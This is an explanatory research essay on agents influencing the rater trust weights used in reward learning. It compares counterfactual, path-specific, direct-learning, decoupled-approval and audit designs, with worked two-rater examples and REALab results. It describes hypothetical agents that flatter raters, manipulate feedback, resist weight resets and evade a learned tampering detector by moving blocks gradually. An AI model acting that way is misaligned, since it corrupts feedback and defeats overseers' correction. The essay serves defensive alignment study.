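The same thing happens if the system stops consulting raters whose weight is low, as Community Notes does in its second round of scoring. With the strict rater gone, only the lenient rating is left. Frozen models of the raters would help in both cases, because the imagined ratings would come from the raters as they are today. Frozen models wouldn't help if a company let its most trusted raters decide which tasks the assistant gets, since the weights would then affect its opportunities.

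*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a comparable failure with a stop button. An agent with no direct interest in the button might still block it before threatening people, if it expects threats to work better on people who can't switch it off.

#### Uninformativeness

The weights must not help the agent predict what will happen next beyond what it can predict from the current state and its own action. Audits like those of Ghasemi and Crowley make this condition hard to satisfy because they bring outside information into the weights. If the agent can see the weights but not the audit signal, a shift towards the strict rater after an unfamiliar answer suggests that the answer was wrong.

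A foreseeing agent may then want to move the weights to learn from them. This can be useful, as when it seeks an audit of a method it is unsure about. It could also submit an answer that it suspects is wrong, just to see which rater gains weight. The ignoring agent has no such reason, because it plans as if its later selves won't see the later weights.

#### Reward that depends only on the state

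Today's reward function must score future states of the world, not future reward functions. A plain weighted sum of ratings meets this condition, but developers could easily break it by adding a term for the weights. Suppose they add a bonus of 0.2 at each of the ten later steps if the strict rater has most of the weight. Even the ignoring agent now values the plain case at 8.5 and the awkward one at 6.5, so it has a reason to look for cases that make the strict rater look good, whether or not that rater deserves it. Hudson's method needs the same assumption because it removes only an agent's instrumental reasons to keep a goal. If the goal includes its own survival, the agent still has a reason to keep it.

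### Leaving out the effects that run through the weights

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises current-reward-function optimisation. It defines part of an environment as delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Rater weights fit this description, because developers learn them when they don't know the right values, and an agent that chooses its own cases can steer them.

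The designer first picks a default action $\bar a$ and works out the weights $W_{\bar a}$ that would follow from it. The agent then scores each available action $a$ by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_{a,\,W_{\bar a}}\right],$$

the total reward if $a$ had all its other effects but the weights took their default values. There are three ways to estimate those values. The designer can simulate a trusted policy, apply a rule for how the weights normally develop, or keep them as they are now. Current-reward-function optimisation corresponds to the last.

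In the two-rater example, the two possible first steps tie whichever default the designer picks. Each is worth 6.5 if the default is the plain case or unchanged weights, and 8.0 if it is the awkward case. The default still matters, because if it is the awkward case, the agent plans to flatter and would give up some reward at the first step for better chances to do so.

This approach can also handle raters who know their weights. The agent replaces the weights everywhere in the imagined future, including wherever raters react to them. If the weights stay equal in the plan, neither rater starts copying the other, and both cases are again worth 6.5. However, the designer must know how raters would behave if their weights were different from their real ones.

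The designer also needs a correct causal diagram, and has to observe the delicate variables and decide which ones to include. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't identify the effects that run along chosen paths, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. For rater weights, it is easy to rerun the update rule with a different first action, but doing so requires ratings and an audit signal for an answer the agent never gave.

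Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the weights are also what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning unlikely to go wrong when nobody is trying to change them. In their simplest experiment, an agent can take a long path for a reward of 1 or a short one for 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. The path-specific agent takes the long path, but if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short one. Similarly, a path-specific agent in the two-rater example wouldn't try to get the lenient rater three quarters of the weight, but it would flatter if a random audit had already given that rater this much.

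A second experiment used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, which determines who keeps using the system. All three ways of estimating the default slowed the change in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Preferences still drifted, as they did even when the recommendations were random, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as intended. Loyalty is the closer parallel to a rater weight, however, and the method did not protect it because the designers hadn't listed it as delicate.

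### Inconsistent plans and missing preparation

An agent that always plans with its current rater weights can undo its own work when those weights change. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that pushes rocks into the goal area and later removes them to make room for diamonds. Similarly, an assistant might spend several steps on a careful critique of a budget, then rewrite it as praise after an audit leads to more weight for the lenient rater.

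The ignoring agent also fails to prepare for changes that it knows are coming. Suppose it starts with the bad estimate of ¼ and ¾, and the developers have announced that they will reset the weights to ½ each after the first step. The agent could give up 0.5 at that step to prepare its material so that both raters would give honest work 0.7 instead of 0.6, which would add 1.0 over the ten later steps. But the agent plans to flatter for 0.75 a step, so it sees no value in preparing, and after the reset it works honestly for 0.6 a step.

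The foreseeing agent would prepare, because it knows that its later self will work honestly. It would also give up as much as 1.0 in value to stop the reset, because ten steps of flattery are worth 7.5 to it, while the prepared honest work is worth only 6.5 after subtracting what it loses by preparing.

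## Can the trust estimate be put beyond the agent's influence?

The foreseeing agent prepares for a change in its rater weights and also resists it, while the ignoring agent does neither. An agent could prepare without resisting if it had no way to push the weights in a direction it could predict. Several designs are meant to achieve this by preventing the agent's first action from affecting its later weights.

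### Reliability as a hidden fact

In what Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward, which it never sees, and treats whatever people tell it as evidence about that reward. A high rating therefore has no value in itself. Under assumptions like those behind current-reward-function optimisation, such an agent has no reason to influence the data it gets from people except to make the data more informative. In the grid world of rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds.

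In the two-rater example, let the hidden fact be which rater is right about flattery, with even odds at the start. Suppose the designers specify that an audit sides with that rater three times in four. If an audit sides with the strict rater, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{strict is right}) = \frac{\frac12 \cdot \frac34}{\frac12 \cdot \frac34 + \frac12 \cdot \frac14} = \frac34.$$

This number equals the strict rater's weight after an audit of the plain case. Dividing the mistaken rater's weight by 3 is the same arithmetic as a Bayesian update at odds of 3 to 1.

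The difference lies in how the agent plans. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the agent's action and $d$ the audit result. A consistent Bayesian agent satisfies

$$\sum_d P(d \mid a)\, P(\theta \mid d, a) = P(\theta)$$

for every action. If it averages the beliefs it might end up with over the results it expects, it gets back the belief it has now, so it can't plan to become convinced of something. An agent that recognises the awkward case knows that the audit will side with the lenient rater, whoever is right about flattery. The result is then no evidence about flattery, and the odds stay even.

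The expected value of flattery now equals the probability that the lenient rater is right, while honest work is worth 0.6 whether or not that rater is right. Over the ten later steps, the agent expects the following.

| What the agent knows about the first audit | Expected intended reward over ten later steps |
| --- | --- |
| It can already predict the result | 6.0 |
| It can't predict the result, which will be right three times in four | 6.75 |
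| It can't predict the result, which will settle the question | 8.0 |

In the middle row, for instance, the audit favours each rater half the time, so the agent's expected reward is 6 for honest work and 7.5 for flattery. The agent would give up as much as 0.75 of reward at the first step for an informative audit, but nothing for one it knows will favour the lenient rater.

#### When the model of the raters is wrong

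The identity above holds only if the agent uses the same model to predict audit results and to learn from them, and it could easily use different ones. Nobody observes the intended reward, so the agent can't learn from data how ratings and audits depend on it. Everitt and colleagues therefore conclude that designers must specify that relationship by hand. But the agent may still learn from experience which cases make which rater look unreliable.

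Suppose the designers' rule treats every audit as typical, at odds of 3 to 1, while the agent has learned to recognise awkward cases. The agent can then predict that its later self will give the lenient rater a probability of ¾ after the awkward case and ¼ after the plain one. The ten later steps look worth 7.5 after the awkward case and 6 after the plain one, which restores the original gain of 1.5.

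Pressure on raters causes a similar failure. A common rule assumes that people's actions serve the task they want done, apart from some noise. That assumption doesn't hold for data the agent has tampered with. If the agent wears the strict rater down until that rater gives flattery a 1, then under this rule the new rating counts as evidence that flattery is good.

Everitt and colleagues, citing 2018 work by Ryan Carey, warn that a wrong model can also lead an agent to dismiss a correct update. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) studies robots that estimate a person's preferences from orders and can decline to follow one. A robot obeys less than it should if its model lacks features the person cares about, and irrelevant extra features make it more obedient. The paper therefore recommends erring towards a more complex model. This is a reason not to give each rater a single reliability number.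 If the model has a separate feature for unfamiliar methods, the strict rater's mistake in the awkward case need not count against that rater's view of flattery.

The same paper suggests a way to detect a model that is too simple. A robot that uses one standard estimation method should nearly always obey a person's first order, so if its model implies that it should disobey that order, this is evidence that the model is missing something.

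#### Pressing raters for information

An agent that values information may seek it in undesirable ways. In the table, certainty about the raters is worth 2.0 more than ignorance, and with a thousand later steps it would be worth 200. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) describes the same risk as using a person as an "information pump".

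Ward's setting has several AI agents, each serving a different person. In his hypothetical example, two agents make vaccines for people who want different mixes, and one agent could gain by poisoning the other's human so that the other agent gets no feedback. To prevent this, he proposes having every agent assume that people's values are similar. The other human's choices then provide information about what the agent's own human wants, and the agent would lose that information by poisoning the other human.

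Rohin Shah objects in a comment that this is temporary at best, because the agent eventually learns as much as it can and then starts manipulating people. Ward also lists this problem as a drawback. In the two-rater example, the value of information shrinks quickly. Once the agent is 99 per cent sure that the strict rater is right, certainty would add only 0.04 over ten steps. The low value of further information doesn't by itself give a direct learner a reason to corrupt the ratings. But the learner may have a reason if the ratings also decide which tasks the assistant gets, and the need for honest information no longer deters it.

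### Weights from a history that didn't happen

Another design bases the weights on what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a reward written in an envelope. If the agent must maximise the reward that was in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence that reward. If it must maximise the reward that *will* be there in an hour, it can write one itself. If it must maximise the reward that *would have been* there had the agent never been switched on, it can still write its own message, but that message reveals nothing about what would otherwise have been there. The same construction makes any reward-learning process uninfluenceable, so its result depends only on facts the agent can discover.

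For rater weights, an agent that was never switched on is a poor comparison, because the raters would have had nothing to rate. The designers can instead choose a fixed safe policy. If $\tilde w_{m,t}$ is the weight that rater $m$ would have had at step $t$ under that policy, the agent maximises

$$\sum_t \sum_m \tilde w_{m,t}\, y_{m,t}.$$

The ratings $y_{m,t}$ are for what the agent really does, and only the weights come from the alternative history.

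Suppose the safe policy in the two-rater example takes the plain case and then works honestly. The strict rater then has ¾ of the weight at every later step, whatever the agent does first. Flattery therefore earns 0.25, and either first step leads to 6.5.

The ignoring agent also faced a tie at 6.5, but when a coin toss sends it to the awkward case, it plans again with the new weights and flatters. The counterfactual agent still gives the strict rater ¾ of the weight, so it works honestly and achieves a true value of 7. Over both results of the toss, the counterfactual agent averages 6.5, compared with 3.5 for the ignoring agent.

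This depends on choosing a good safe policy. If the safe policy took the awkward case, the lenient rater would have ¾ of the weight throughout. The agent would flatter after either first step, for a true value of 0 or 1. It would have no incentive to move the weights, but they would be wrong from the second step on.

The comparison agents in Armstrong and colleagues' grid-world experiments learned in this way. Their safe policy was to walk straight to the mother, so the right career was whatever she would say. By that measure, they did at least as well as the standard agents. But the researchers built the agents' beliefs about her answer into the set-up, so the results don't show how well an agent could estimate the alternative history for itself.

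According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent can learn to make that estimate if the process that produces the reward function is learnable and stable, and works the same way in both histories. The update rule for rater weights meets these conditions, but the raters may not. A rater who has spent a month with a flattering assistant may give different ratings than they would have after a month with a blunt one.

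The agent may also ignore corrections that its own behaviour prompted. Suppose the designers chose the awkward case followed by honest work as the safe policy, and the agent flatters as a result. The developers notice and cut the lenient rater's weight. The agent still scores its work with the old weights, because under the safe policy it would not have flattered anyone and the developers would not have changed them.

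As a solution, Everitt and colleagues propose making the agent ignore possible changes to the learning process when it plans, just as the ignoring agent does with changes to its weights. The agent then has no reason to stop developers from replacing the counterfactual rule with one that uses the current weights. Developers would still have to notice that the rule was failing.

### Auditing something other than the agent's own work

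Developers could also actually run the safe policy. For example, an older model with fixed parameters could answer a random share of requests, and only audits of its answers would affect the rater weights. The agent's answers would no longer be used to evaluate the raters. This is a form of decoupled feedback, in which a system learns from feedback on something other than the action the agent has just taken.

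#### Experiments with movable rewards

The main experiments on decoupled feedback date from 2020. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world built at DeepMind in which agents can interfere with their feedback. In an ordinary simulation, the reward reaches the agent through a channel it can't alter. In REALab, the distance between two blocks on the floor represents the reward, and the agent can push the blocks or carry them off. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every reading from then on.

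The blocks represent a person or system that provides feedback. Kumar and colleagues intend them to model real problems, including an assistant that persuades its user not to trust sources likely to criticise the assistant. This is close to lowering a strict rater's weight.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents in this world to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1. A large apple behind a locked door was worth 10, and collecting it ended the episode. Some agents learned from approval, a score for an action's long-term merit, and maximised it one step at a time. The approval came from a network trained with secure access to the true reward.

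An ordinary approval agent receives approval for the action it takes, so an action that moves the blocks corrupts its own score. A decoupled agent draws two actions independently from its policy in each state. It carries out one, $a$, and asks for approval of the other, the query $k$. Training then changes only the probability of the query.

The proof that this removes the incentive to tamper is short. Suppose tampering adds an amount $c$ to the approval, and $c$ depends on $a$ but not on $k$. Its average contribution to the policy-gradient update is

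$$\mathbb{E}\left[c\, \nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\right] = \mathbb{E}[c]\; \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\right] = 0.$$

The first equality holds because the two actions are independent, and the second because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. Tampering makes the feedback noisier without making any action more likely on average.

| Agent | What it maximised | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
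| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Observed reward over the episode | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | Approval of its own action | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | Approval of the query | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | Approval of its own action | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | Approval of the query | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reference | True reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

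An episode counted as tampering if the blocks' reading was ever off by more than 10. The reference agent gained nothing from moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6 per cent of episodes, so some of the tampering in every row is probably accidental. One-step approval without decoupling accounted for most of the improvement over the standard agent. The ordinary approval agents didn't seek out blocks, but they exploited any they came across while collecting apples. Decoupling reduced this opportunistic tampering.

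The results are averages over only two training runs. Uesato and colleagues also acknowledge that they assumed accurate approval. People may find decoupled approval harder to give, because they have to judge an action whose results nobody has seen. MONA, a 2025 method that also combines one-step training with approval, leaves the agent an incentive to control the approval it receives now. A separate query is meant to remove that incentive.

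#### Applying this to rater weights

The proof doesn't carry over directly, because a change in weights affects some queries more than others. If the lenient rater's weight rises by $\Delta$, the score of a query changes by

$$\Delta\,(y_{\text{lenient}} - y_{\text{strict}}),$$

which is 0 for honest work and $\Delta$ for flattery. Training on queries would therefore still reinforce flattery once the lenient rater had enough weight.

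Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption too strong for many real settings. They point to "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the feedback on queries about those same actions. For example, if an assistant talks a rater into liking flattery, the rater will also rate flattery higher when asked about it in a separate query.

Independent audits can still remove the reason to steer. Suppose the agent works on one case drawn from its policy, and the system audits another drawn independently from the same policy. The agent's choice of case then doesn't affect how the weights change, so a policy-gradient learner credited only for that choice has no reason to favour the awkward case. But a policy that usually picks awkward cases will also supply more of them for auditing. If a developer compares whole policies, one that always picks the awkward case can finish with 8.0, while one that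 always picks the plain case finishes with 6.5.

The agent may also influence which situations arise. If the budget assistant's offers to write covering notes lead more users to ask for them, a second answer drawn for auditing will often be a covering note too, even if another model writes it. Using only the first request in each conversation would prevent this, at least until the assistant's behaviour changes what users come to it for.

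A fixed bank of cases, chosen before training, would close both routes, but it has to be representative and can go out of date. If the developers collected it before the agent learned to flatter, it may contain no flattery, and the lenient rater will look reliable. Decoupled approval draws its queries from the agent's current policy so that feedback stays relevant to what the agent now does. Developers who want weights that the agent can't influence have to give up some of that relevance.

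### Auditing more often

The gain of 1.5 in the two-rater example depends on the system auditing only the first step. Suppose the system also audits each later step after scoring it. The first audit of flattery then returns the weights to ½ each, so the agent gains only 0.15 from the awkward case, as it did with an unexpected audit of the second step. Delaying the flattery doesn't help the agent, because an audit follows whenever it happens.

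If the system audits each later step at random with probability $p$, the agent can flatter until an audit catches it. This happens after at most ten steps, and each one earns 0.15 more than honest work, so the expected gain is

$$0.15 \times \frac{1 - (1-p)^{10}}{p}.$$

This assumes that the system always audits the first step. If it audits that step with probability $p$ too, the weights are also less likely to move at all, and the gain is multiplied by $p$. The table shows both cases for an agent that can see its weights. The probabilities 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 are those Ghasemi and Crowley tried in their grid world.

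| Audit probability $p$ | Gain if the first step is always audited | Gain if every step has the same audit probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.43 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

If the audit probability is the same at every step, the agent's expected gain never exceeds 0.15, however rare the audits are and however long the run lasts. Rare audits take longer to correct the weights, but they also change them less often. The agent gains most when the system audits heavily at a predictable point, such as an initial calibration period, and less afterward.

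The limit is nonzero and depends on the example's numbers. Here, an audit of flattery moves the weights back exactly as far as an audit of the awkward case moved them away. If the agent could collect several awkward cases before it flattered, undoing the change would take more than one audit.

The order of updating and scoring also matters. When only the first step was audited, updating the weights before scoring, as Ghasemi and Crowley do, raised the gain to 2. If the system audits every step and keeps that order, flattery after the awkward case earns only 0.5, because the weights return to ½ before the system scores it. The agent therefore works honestly. It still earns 0.5 more by starting with the awkward case, but that answer is correct and no longer leads to flattery.

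Auditing every step is hardly practical. If developers had an accurate signal for every answer, they could train on it and do without the raters.

### Freezing the weights

Developers can remove the agent's influence over the trust estimate by fixing the weights. If both weights are ½, the agent works honestly after either case and has no reason to prefer one.

Ghasemi and Crowley update trust during training because raters may become lazy or sycophantic, perhaps only in some parts of a task. Suppose the strict rater grows tired and starts to give flattery 0.3 instead of 0. With the weights frozen at ½, flattery now earns 0.65, and the agent flatters for the rest of the run. If the weights could still change, one audit of flattery would raise the strict rater's weight to 0.68. Flattery would then earn about 0.52, and honest work would earn more again.

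Refitting the weights between training runs is a compromise that still lets the agent influence the new weights if its own outputs supply the data. Kumar and colleagues make a similar point about offline training, where a system learns only from data collected in advance. They expect realistic deployments to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which gives the agent another chance to influence its feedback. Refitting on a fixed bank of cases or an older model's answers would avoid this influence, but the problems with those sources would remain.

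### What secures the audit signal?

Apart from frozen weights, these designs mostly rely on an accurate audit signal. Ghasemi and Crowley use rules that people write in advance as their checks, and they regard this as the main limitation of their method. In their grid world, the rule exposed the biased raters only because those raters lied about lava as well as candy. Raters who reported lava accurately and falsely praised only the candy would have passed every such audit. If such raters had made up 80 per cent of the pool, the agent would still have settled on the candy.

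Ghasemi and Crowley suggest automating the discovery of rules as the next step. A learned check could cover far more, but it would give the agent something new to exploit. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering with the blocks. The detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent it hadn't seen before. They then trained a new agent with a penalty based on the detector's output, and ended any episode in which the detector gave tampering a probability above 50%.

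The new agent tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector. The agent alternated between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, instead of carrying one to where it wanted it. The detector had been accurate on agents that weren't trying to evade it, but this was a poor guide to its performance in training.

A learned audit model could fail in the same way, with worse results for rater weights. Suppose the agent finds a polished style of flattery that the audit model scores as 1 when its true value is 0. Each audit then lowers the strict rater's weight. Starting from equal weights, with every step scored and then audited, flattery earns 0.5 on the first step, 0.75 on the second and 0.9 on the third, for a total of about 9.1 over ten steps. Honest work earns 6, so the agent gains 3.1 without needing an awkward case.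 The frequent audits that had limited its gain to 0.15 now increase it. The audit model doesn't have to be this wrong, because any score above 0.5 for flattery moves weight to the lenient rater.

If developers retrain the audit model on the agent's outputs, the agent may also be able to influence that model. Its actions could then affect the rater weights and its later reward through the audit model. Freezing the audit model removes that causal path, but a frozen model can't learn to recognise a new style of flattery.

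Uesato and colleagues recommend combining detection with a training method that doesn't reward undetected tampering, and suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a system. For rater weights, developers could set aside some audits that never affect the weights and check whether the trust estimates match their results. This would help reveal whether the agent had skewed the audited cases. The check would be less useful if both sets of audits came from the same flawed model.

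Computer security can protect part of the process. Developers can keep the audit code and the stored weights on machines that the agent can't reach, although Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation will hold indefinitely as agents become more capable. Isolation is hardest when an audit needs human judgement. Kumar and colleagues note that an agent is more likely to influence its supervisor by accident if the task involves talking to that person than if it involves moving objects. In the budget example, persuasive writing can't sway a program that redoes the sums, but the program can't judge a covering note. A human auditor could judge the note, but would have to read what the assistant wrote and might be influenced by it.
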